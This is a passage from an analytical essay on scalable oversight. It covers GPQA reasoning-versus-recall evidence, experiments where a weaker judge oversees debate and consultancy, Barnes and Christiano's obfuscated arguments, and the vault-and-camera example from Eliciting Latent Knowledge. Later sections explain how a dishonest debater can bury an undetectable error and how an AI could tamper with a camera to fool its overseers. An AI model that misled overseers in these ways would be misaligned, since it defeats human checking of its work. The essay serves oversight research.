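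Longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers because the models attempted more questions instead of saying "I don't know". At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, attempted many questions it had previously declined, and these accounted for 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA. In one case, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly confident in the date, which was wrong.

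Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little benefit. Let A be the true answer, M the trained model and R its final response. Writing I(X; Y) for the amount of information that Y carries about X, they show that

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

However long a model reasons, its response can't contain more information about the answer than the model learned in training. If the training data included nothing about a stranger's birthday, more reasoning won't improve on a one-in-365 guess. This limit applies most directly to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. It doesn't restrict how well a model can derive new conclusions from facts it has learned.

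In an experiment with 200 questions about obscure, connected facts, longer reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when the model could search a collection of documents. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged. Extra reasoning can therefore help a model find and combine available information, but it can't make up for missing information.

These results give SciReas-Pro some support. Zhao and colleagues tested the same two models that Li and colleagues used for their filter, and found no consistent gain in recall between low and high effort. If o4-mini gained almost nothing on plain facts but 5.2 points on GPQA, better recall probably wasn't the main cause of the GPQA gain. It could still have contributed, since working through a long calculation may help a model recall a formula even if thinking longer doesn't help it recall an award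 winner.

Going from no reasoning to some reasoning improves recall much more than adding further reasoning does. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with virtually no reasoning to 41.4% at low effort. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. A comparison between no reasoning and some reasoning would therefore mix gains in recall with gains in inference, especially on specialist questions. Comparing a little reasoning with a lot, as SciReas-Pro does, avoids most of this problem.

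### Small models that know few facts

A model that does badly on pure fact tests but well on GPQA would be evidence that GPQA doesn't mainly reward stored facts. Small models are the natural place to look, since they have less room to store them. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B fits the pattern quite well:

| Model, with reasoning on | SimpleQA | GPQA, main set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 55.8% |
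| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 63.8% |

Claude answered almost eight times as many SimpleQA questions correctly as Qwen3-8B, but its GPQA score was only 8 points higher. The SimpleQA figures come from Zhao and colleagues, who told Qwen3-8B to answer only when it was sure. That instruction doesn't explain Qwen3-8B's low score, because the model was still wrong more than 90% of the time without it.

The GPQA figure is less reliable. Li and colleagues report 55.8% for Qwen3-8B both with and without reasoning, and such an exact match would be a surprising coincidence. Lyu and colleagues measured only 37.9% for the same model without retrieval. That is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it would make the pattern much weaker.

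Other differences between the tests could also explain the pattern. GPQA offers four options, so a model that has only partly learned a fact may identify the right answer, while SimpleQA offers none. SimpleQA also covers topics from science to television, and a small model's training may have concentrated on science, so it could have learned a lot of textbook science but very little about award winners. The original Qwen, which is even smaller, had already learned most of the facts that its mathematics-trained version used on GPQA.

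The pattern is therefore evidence that GPQA doesn't test the same kind of obscure knowledge as SimpleQA, but GPQA could still test textbook knowledge of chemistry, physics and biology. To check whether a small model lacks that textbook knowledge, as an outsider would, researchers could ask it for the facts needed for each GPQA question, without giving options. If it answered many questions correctly after failing on their facts, it would have to be deriving those facts, guessing or remembering the answers.

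### GPQA scores since 2023

When Rein and colleagues released GPQA, their best result with GPT-4 was 39%, only a little above the non-experts' 34%. Less than three years later, leading models were answering nearly every question in the Diamond subset correctly. The scores below come from Vals AI's independent results, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), except the last, which comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

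| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% |

The two organisations may test models differently, so the last two rows don't establish which model is better. A gap of 0.8 points is fewer than two of the 198 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at its "xhigh" setting and 96.1% at "max", so it missed seven or eight questions either way. The official answers to some of these questions may be wrong.

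In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best models. Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases. Saturation also makes it nearly useless to compare these models at different levels of reasoning effort, because more reasoning can't correct many answers when only seven or eight are wrong. Researchers who want to repeat the experiment will need weaker models or harder questions.

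### Reasoning, knowledge or exposure

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, but that alone doesn't show that the rise measures progress in reasoning. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, an undated opinion post from From the New World, argues that GPQA can't show that models reason better than people because it tests highly specific expertise. A reader with a doctorate in organic chemistry replied that most chemists with that degree would probably miscount the compounds in one question unless they wrote out every form. For a chemist, at least, that question seems to test patient enumeration more than knowledge of rare facts.

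Models released years apart differ in what they know as well as in how they reason. Comparing one model with its reasoning mode on and off removes most of the difference in knowledge. Vals AI reports both scores on Diamond for several models, along with the average number of tokens used per question.

| Model | Off | On | Tokens, off | Tokens, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 47.7% | 62.4% | 2,170 | 5,890 |
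| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% | 1,760 | 13,570 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.4% | 75.0% | 1,870 | 8,770 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% | 2,490 | 9,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 1,960 | 10,490 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6% | 76.5% | 6,370 | 6,290 |

The reasoning mode added 4 to 15 points for every model except Gemini. Gemini used about as many tokens with the mode off as with it on, so it was probably reasoning at similar length in its visible answer. Vals AI prompts every model to reason step by step, so the others still reasoned briefly with the mode off. The gains may therefore understate how much reasoning helps compared with answering immediately.

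Scores with the mode off also rose. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet while using only about 200 more tokens per question, and it beat o1, a model built for long reasoning. Longer reasoning can't explain much of that improvement. The newer model may know more science, or it may reason better in about the same number of tokens. Opus is also Anthropic's larger line of models, so some of the difference may come from size.

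A third possibility is that models have already seen the questions. GPQA's makers asked for the questions to be kept offline, but researchers have not always done so. Li and colleagues print one in full in their paper, and Vals AI's page shows a sample question and several worked examples. Models can also learn from private copies or from practice questions written to resemble GPQA. A model that had memorised an answer could give it at any effort setting, without knowing the science or reasoning about it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have affected their analysis. Epoch AI compares developers' own Diamond scores with scores from its standardised runs, which can reveal inflated reporting but not memorised questions.

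Researchers could test for exposure by having specialists write new questions under GPQA's original rules and keeping them private. If models, but not human experts, scored much lower on these than on the published questions, exposure would be a likely cause of the gap. If models scored about as well on both sets, the rise would have to come from knowledge or reasoning. Researchers could then give an older model the facts that a newer one used, or let it reason for longer, and measure how much closer each change brought its score to the newer model's.

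## Oversight experiments with missing information and with weaker reasoning

An overseer facing a hard question can usually read the stronger system's answer, ask for an explanation and look for mistakes instead of answering from scratch. Researchers have tested whether this help improves an overseer's judgement, mostly using debate and consultancy. The results depend a good deal on whether the overseer is missing a document or is less capable.

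### How debate and consultancy work

In a *debate*, two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, argue for different answers to a question. A weaker judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. In *consultancy*, one system argues for an answer and the judge can question that system. Researchers usually reduce each multiple-choice question to the correct answer and one wrong answer, so a judge who guesses will score 50% on average.

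In the standard form of consultancy, researchers tell the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the consultant defends whichever answer it would have chosen itself. If it is right on 80% of the questions, the same judge scores 80% without catching any of the consultant's mistakes.

Because the rules affect consultancy scores so much, researchers also need to know how well the judge does alone. Suppose a judge scores 70% alone, 60% after consultancy and 68% after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by eight points, but the judge would have done better without either.

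### Stories that the judge cannot read

Most early debate experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't. Debaters quote from the story to support their arguments, and a program marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly.

The first debate experiments, in which human debaters took one or two turns each, didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had more success with AI debaters. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and better with consultancy than alone.

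The quotations may have been more useful than the arguments. Kenton and colleagues point out that Khan's judges did even better when they saw the verified quotations alone. Extra rounds of debate didn't help either. Once a judge has read the decisive sentence of a story, they have the information they lacked and may not need anyone to argue about it.

Verified quotations work because everyone accepts the story as the authority on what happened in it. There is often no such authority when one side knows more about the subject. In a debate on the nickel question, one side could argue that urease needs nickel, so urea builds up. The other could argue that nitrate reductase, the enzyme that begins the breakdown of nitrate, needs nickel, so nitrate builds up. The second claim is false, because that enzyme uses molybdenum, but a physicist with no source to check would find the two arguments equally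 plausible and have little reason to choose one answer over the other.

### Nine tasks with and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest comparison across different gaps between judge and debaters, with nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five "closed" tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, logic and GPQA. The ninth task used questions with images, which the judge could also see.

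Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading Google model in 2024, served as debater and consultant. Four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, served as judges. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
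| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if debate had no effect. GPT-3.5's result on the closed tasks is weak evidence, because with four judges, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about one time in seven. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had little or no benefit on the closed tasks. On the task with images, the difference was not significant.

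Debate beat standard consultancy on both the hidden-article and the closed tasks, but standard consultancy is a weak baseline because half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. On the hidden-article tasks, judges did best when they could read the article themselves, so debate only partly made up for not having it.

Debate looked more useful when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second debater had to oppose the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more right ones. On the closed tasks, overall accuracy stayed about the same because these effects roughly cancelled out. Debate might still be better for an overseer who most needs to catch errors.

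Using three rounds instead of one did not help, and letting judges reason step by step before deciding either had no clear effect or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who wrote out their own reasoning paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. They also suggest that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates, which would put debate at a disadvantage compared with having the judge answer unaided.

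### GPQA with an expert's explanation

GPQA appears in both groups of tasks. In the closed version, the judge and debaters see only the question and two answers. In GPQA-extractive, the debaters also see an expert's explanation of the correct answer, and the judge sees only the parts of it that they quote.

This allows a comparison on the same questions, although Kenton and colleagues test differences between procedures only for groups of tasks, not for GPQA alone. With 128 questions, chance typically moves a score by about four percentage points, so only a large difference between the two versions would be informative.

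The information gap in GPQA-extractive is quite different from the knowledge gap between a chemist and a non-expert colleague. The expert's explanation sets out why one answer to a particular question is correct, so it would break the handover test's rule of supplying only general facts. A debater defending the wrong answer has to find support in a text written to explain the right one, and the judge knows that any verified quotation comes from an expert. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation makes GPQA much simpler.

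A human non-expert lacks years of training in the subject. The stronger system may have learned from thousands of sources, with no single page that settles the question. Success on GPQA-extractive would show that debaters can pass on the contents of an expert's explanation, but an overseer who already had that explanation would do better to read it than to judge a debate about it.

### Errors that judges could have checked

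In principle, debate seems better suited to a reasoning gap. Suppose one debater answers the block question with 25 centimetres and the other with 50. The first debater can point out that its opponent ignored the energy lost in the collision. A judge who knows conservation of momentum can check that one step without doing the rest of the calculation.

Judges sometimes fail at such checks. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems that state every fact the solver needs. In 11 of those, the judge made its own logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use the objection.

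The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Six had ambiguous questions, which let the dishonest debater choose a convenient interpretation. The judge needed outside information to settle the dispute in only one transcript. There are too few transcripts to give reliable rates, and TruthfulQA's facts are much less specialised than GPQA's. But the PrOntoQA failures show that a judge can still decide wrongly after having every fact and hearing a correct objection.

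Separate debates on 100 GSM8K problems, with seven debating models and four judges, gave results similar to those from Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks. Debate did slightly better than consultancy but didn't consistently beat the judge alone. More persuasive debaters didn't make judges more accurate, although they had in some of the hidden-story experiments. School mathematics is a poor test for the strongest judge, GPT-4o, because it could already solve most such problems.

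### Training the judge on MMLU-Pro

If models judge debates badly because they have had no practice, training should help. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* tests this on MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the most plausible of the nine wrong answers. One GPT-4o debater then defended that answer, and another defended the correct one.

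The researchers trained judges on 500 debates along with the correct answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions without debates. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 new questions. For the last row, each debater wrote four versions of every speech and used the one GPT-4o rated best.

| | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 69.20% | 73.00% |
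| Debaters the same model as the judge | 69.75% | 77.65% |
| GPT-4o debaters | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| GPT-4o debaters, best of four speeches | 75.20% | 79.75% |

Debate added 6 to 7 points at best. For GPT-3.5, nearly all of the gain required stronger debaters. But for GPT-4o mini, debates between copies of itself raised the score over no debate by about three quarters as much as debates between ordinary GPT-4o debaters did. A judge can't learn new facts from a copy of itself, so much of GPT-4o mini's gain probably came from the written reasoning in the debates. The results aren't separated by subject, so they don't show whether the extra gain from GPT-4o debaters came from facts or better inference.

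The same researchers also tried debate on GPQA, without success. GPQA was too small to train on, so they used only untrained judges. Untrained judges had also failed on MMLU-Pro, so the failure is not evidence that GPQA poses a special problem for debate.

The debaters' limited ability is another likely cause. GPT-4o answers only about half of GPQA Diamond correctly, so on many questions neither debater would have known which answer was right. Such a debate can't substitute for a dispute between experts. Current models do far better, so the experiment is worth repeating.

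In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes Elicit's work on MMLU as very preliminary and calls for more evidence. He adds that the larger aim is to train models to be truthful, whereas these experiments mostly improve the supervisor's accuracy. Training debaters may help with both. According to Quanta Magazine, Michael's group found that non-expert judges recognised the truth more often when the debaters had been trained to win.

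### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) changed the rules of debate. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads it and decides whether to agree. Both can then make further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct.

In this setup, no participant has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. The researchers compare the setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer explains its solution but there is no critic. They also test a judge who sees only the question and the solution, and who serves much the same purpose as the unaided judge in earlier studies.

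The experiments tested code with competitive programming problems and logic with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. A computer can check the answers to both. The judge sees the whole problem, so no documents are missing, and obscure facts probably matter less than they do on GPQA.

The main score, macro-F1, needs some explanation. The researchers calculate F1 separately for correct and incorrect solutions, then average the two:

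F1 = 2 × right verdicts of that kind ÷ (all verdicts of that kind + all solutions of that kind)

Macro-F1 penalises a judge that accepts every solution. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

In June 2026 the researchers added olympiad-style mathematics to their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations of models and task.

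| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
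| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The preprint, which covers only code and logic, reports that debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs. The post covers eight cases from five pairs of models, because three pairs did both code and mathematics. It says that debate helped in five cases and had no effect on "the other two", which doesn't account for the eighth. The researchers' later figures show five significant gains and three failures: gpt-oss on code, and the smaller Qwen pair on both code and mathematics.

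In mathematics, debate looks less successful when compared with showing the judge only the solution than when compared with consultancy. Consultancy made all three mathematics judges 7 to 11 points worse than they were with the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that consultancy often persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions. With debate, the gpt-oss judge did only about as well as with the solution alone, and the smaller Qwen judge did worse. The larger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points over consultancy but only about 5 over the solution alone.

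The logic results and the code results for the larger Qwen pair don't have this weakness. In these three cases, debate beat both alternatives by at least 14 points, and judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. That is a better trade-off than Kenton and colleagues found when they forced the second debater to disagree.

### Summarising instead of checking

One programming example shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program rejected a sum only if it was less than the number of nodes, n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. According to an earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic stated the correct minimum and pointed out that the program would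 fail for three nodes with a sum of 3, since the minimum is 5. The judge then calculated the minimum itself and rejected the program.

In a failed example, the critic correctly objected that another program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The gpt-oss judge had all the information it needed to check this, but it misread the program. It wrote a table that appeared to check the objection but used a special rule for zero that wasn't in the code, and then it dismissed the objection.

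Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges did their own checking, such as working through an example. The rates below cover only correct verdicts.

| Debater / judge, task | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's first statement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, logic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
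| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 67% | 53% | 25% |

In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked less once it could read a critic's opinion, and tended instead to summarise what each side had claimed. Elasky and colleagues report that the least capable judges were less likely to check and made more mistakes when they did, including elementary arithmetic errors. A weak judge may find it easier to repeat a critic's view than to trace a program, but the transcripts can't establish that this is the cause.

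The critic also has to be better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had almost no advantage over a judge who saw only the solution, so more checking might not have helped these judges much. Neither condition was met in those pairs, so the data can't show which mattered more.

The post's suggestion that judges must exceed some threshold of ability fits the results only loosely. gpt-oss-20B was the best of the three judges on code when shown only the solution, scoring 0.789. It failed to gain from the critic partly because it was already about as good as the critic.

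Even the successful judges may not have checked very independently. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's own, so using the critic's verdict directly would have given nearly the same result. For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 87.5% when the critic was right to 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers say the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they exclude the judge's wrong verdicts.

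Copying a more accurate critic is useful if the critic is honest. But overseers also want protection against a system that is mistaken or trying to mislead them. A judge who usually follows the critic provides little protection against either.

### Michael's objections

Michael raised two objections in a comment on the post. The first was that debate could get a higher macro-F1 than consultancy even if judges were only guessing. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, and guessing gives a higher macro-F1 when verdicts are more evenly split. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 by accepting half of them, but about 0.40 by accepting 90%.

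Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. Its judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would have scored 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, whereas the actual difference was 14 points. They also used Youden's J, the share of correct solutions a judge accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. A judge that guesses at random averages zero on this measure, however often it accepts. All five gains remained significant when measured this way.

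The reply shows that debate improved the judges' verdicts, but macro-F1 can make a small gain in accuracy look large. On mathematics, the larger Qwen pair's 15.5-point macro-F1 gain over consultancy corresponded to a 2.5-point gain in accuracy, or about 18 more correct verdicts out of 738. On code, the same pair gained 7.6 points of accuracy, and the two logic pairs gained about 11 points each.

Michael's second objection was that the procedure wasn't adversarial debate. He argued that a critic who is free to agree resembles a "scaffolded grader", and that oversight researchers need to test what happens when the two sides have opposing goals. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their procedure was not adversarial, and they plan to train models under both adversarial and cooperative rules. In their proposed cooperative version, the two sides compete for reward only when they disagree, and both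 lose if they agree on a wrong answer.

This objection limits the results more than the first one does. The experiments show that an independent second opinion can help a weak judge catch mistakes in code and logic, but they provide much less evidence about a critic that deliberately tries to get a wrong answer accepted.

### Answers graded without their reasoning

Mathematics is also problematic as a test of oversight because a model can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. A critic may then correctly reject a step even though the answer is right. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the preprint for this reason. In one trial, a critic accepted an unproved claim that the whole solution depended on, and the final answer happened to be correct.

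Elasky and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised answers, so they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months. They reported in the earlier version of the post that the models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. They therefore proposed grading each part of a solution separately. The mathematics results they added in June still use final answers, so they don't show whether judges learned to recognise sound reasoning.

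Faulty answer keys can be even more damaging. In the researchers' earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the rate at which judges accepted wrong programs from 30%, when they saw only the program, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to unclear instructions and broken tests. Debaters could correctly defend a good program that a broken test had rejected, and a judge who agreed would be marked wrong. A similar experiment on Humanity's Last Exam would have the same problem, because experts dispute some of its official answers.

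### Changing the gap on the same questions

Experiments that hide a story from the judge differ from experiments on mathematics in the task as well as in what the judge lacks. Debate about a story may help the judge because quotations are easy to use, because the judge starts with so little information, or because stories are simpler than proofs. Using the same questions in both kinds of experiment would rule out some of these explanations.

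Elasky and colleagues gave the same Qwen3.5-122B debates about code to a weaker and a stronger judge. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-35B judged, but by only 3.3 points when Qwen3.5-122B judged. The two judges scored almost the same after debate (0.833 and 0.837), so the gain shrank because the stronger judge did better under consultancy. This is good evidence that the benefit of debate depends on the judge's ability as well as the type of task.

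The size of the benefit also depends on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut the smaller judge's gain to 7.3 points, because the original had made it judge correct solutions too harshly when it had no critic. The larger judge's gain under the simpler prompt was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a more direct way to create a reasoning gap. The researchers switched off a judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, while leaving its stored knowledge unchanged. They then trained models with one speech, with a speech and an opponent's reply, or with those two and a further reply from the first speaker. With the weakened judge, each added speech made verdicts more reliable during training and raised accuracy. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the third speech made no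 difference.

That fits the idea that debate can make up for weak reasoning, though the researchers call the result tentative. It also suggests that rebuttals may matter more in some settings than they did for Elasky and colleagues, whose judges did about as well with only the critic's first statement. But models recall fewer facts when they can't reason first, so the weakened judge probably had a small knowledge gap too.

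Nobody has yet cleanly separated the effects of missing information and weaker reasoning on graduate-level questions. Researchers could hold debates between current models on GPQA and show them to one judge with its reasoning on or off, and with or without a list of relevant general facts like those in KRUX. They would also need the judge's score without a debate in each of these four conditions. If debate helped a judge that could reason but had no list, and the benefit vanished once the judge had the list, the debaters were probably supplying facts. If debate still helped a judge that had the list but couldn't reason at length, it was probably making up for weak reasoning.

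The experiment would also need human judges. Nearly all the judges in these studies are language models, and in Elasky and colleagues' work the judge always came from the same family as the debaters. Such a judge may find the debaters' explanations unusually easy to follow, but it may also overlook the same errors. It has usually been trained on textbooks in every subject, so the gaps in its knowledge are unlikely to resemble a physicist's ignorance of chemistry. Judges like GPQA's original non-experts would more closely resemble the people these methods are meant to help.

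## Which gap future overseers are likely to face

Human judges would make these experiments more realistic, but researchers would still have to choose the right questions. Practising on questions about obscure facts may teach researchers little if future systems outperform people mostly because their reasoning is too long for people to follow. Such questions may be more useful than their critics think if the systems also know things that nobody can look up.

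### The argument against trivia-heavy sets

Niels Rogge's complaint about obscure facts in Humanity's Last Exam was an objection to the exam as a measure of AI progress. Critics could also object to using trivia-heavy sets in oversight research, and the argument would go roughly like this:

1. An overseer who lacks a fact can look it up or read it in a verified quotation.
2. An overseer who can't follow a long inference can't check it in either of those ways.
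3. Systems more capable than any person will be ahead mainly in inference.
4. Success at overseeing answers to recall-bound questions therefore says little about overseeing such systems.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, and two of its premises are reconstructions. The claim about looking up facts generalises from the debates about hidden stories, where a verified quotation could give the judge the missing information. Researchers who work on those debates don't make the general claim. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes reading comprehension as a common proxy for sandwiching, because repeatable tests with real experts and non-experts are hard to design. Kenton and colleagues call the limit on the judge artificial and say it restricts what the experiments can show about debate.

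The claim that future systems will surpass their overseers mainly in inference is also a reconstruction. The argument depends on it, because if those systems also had a large lead in knowledge, practice on missing facts would be relevant. The claim about long inferences has much better support, from experiments by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions. Each debater broke an answer into smaller claims, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim at a time until it reached something the judge could assess. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but neither debater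 knows which step is wrong.

For example, suppose two people debate whether 8,633 is a prime number. The honest debater says it isn't, citing Fermat's theorem that if p is a prime greater than 2, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so the number can't be prime. The calculation takes fewer than 20 multiplications, but it doesn't reveal the factors.

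The dishonest debater says that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor below 93, and there are only 24 primes below 93. The debater therefore makes 24 claims, that 2 doesn't divide 8,633, that 3 doesn't, and so on up to 89. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can only find it by trying them. A judge with time to check one claim at random has a 1 in 24 chance of picking the false one, which is the claim about 89 (8,633 is 89 × 97). Otherwise the judge will see the dishonest debater make a true claim. The dishonest debater can also make the honest one's complaint about a correct proof, by saying that there must be an error somewhere in the proof of Fermat's theorem.

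A judge could check all 24 claims in a few minutes. Barnes and Christiano's own example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a short, standard proof would be easy to find, unlike the factors of a huge number.

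The physics questions worried the researchers more. They thought that on every question they had been studying, a dishonest debater could build an argument that looked just like an honest one. The debater chooses sub-claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. With ten such claims for a wrong answer, the chance that all ten are true is less than 1 in 1,000, provided they are independent. The debater then almost certainly has a false claim to build on, without needing to know which.

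Random checks will catch such an argument only if errors are common. Suppose a judge can check 20 steps of a 1,000-step argument. The judge has a 2% chance of finding an error if one step is wrong, and about an 88% chance if 100 are. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

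Honest arguments can be long too. Two of the honest physics arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. To side with the honest debater on a final claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, a level Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

These results support the claim that overseers can't check a long inference by looking things up, but they also make it harder to separate reasoning from knowledge. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. The expert's reasoning may be short because it uses concepts the layperson lacks, and the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience that is hard to put into an argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes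 a similar problem with computations. An AI system may be able to judge a short version of a computation when the version people can judge is too long for the system to produce.

A knowledge gap can therefore become a reasoning gap when a system has to justify its answer using only what the overseer already understands. The mechanics teacher's remembered shortcut for the colliding blocks is a small example. Much of what critics would call better reasoning could equally be the result of knowing more.

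The evidence is limited because Barnes and Christiano worked with human debaters and give examples of judges being fooled rather than a rate. Theorists have since designed debate rules to avoid this problem, but it is unclear how well they would work with real AI systems.

### Facts that nobody can look up

AI systems already know more than any one person, which is an argument for knowledge-heavy questions. Claude Mythos Preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, for example, is probably beyond any individual. A panel of specialists with a good library could close much of this gap, but they would have more trouble with a fact that no library holds, or one they didn't realise they were missing, like the fact about birds that the physicist needed for the barred-chicken question.

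Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a more extreme case, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Such a sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out what happens to the diamond or the camera.

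In one version, the system uses a fact about transistors. Physical principles that people don't understand cause a computer's memory to become corrupted under conditions that look harmless. The fact is general, so supplying it wouldn't break the rules of the handover test. An overseer who had it might recognise the tampering, which would make the question recall-bound for that overseer. But no search would have found the fact, and only the system under supervision could supply it.

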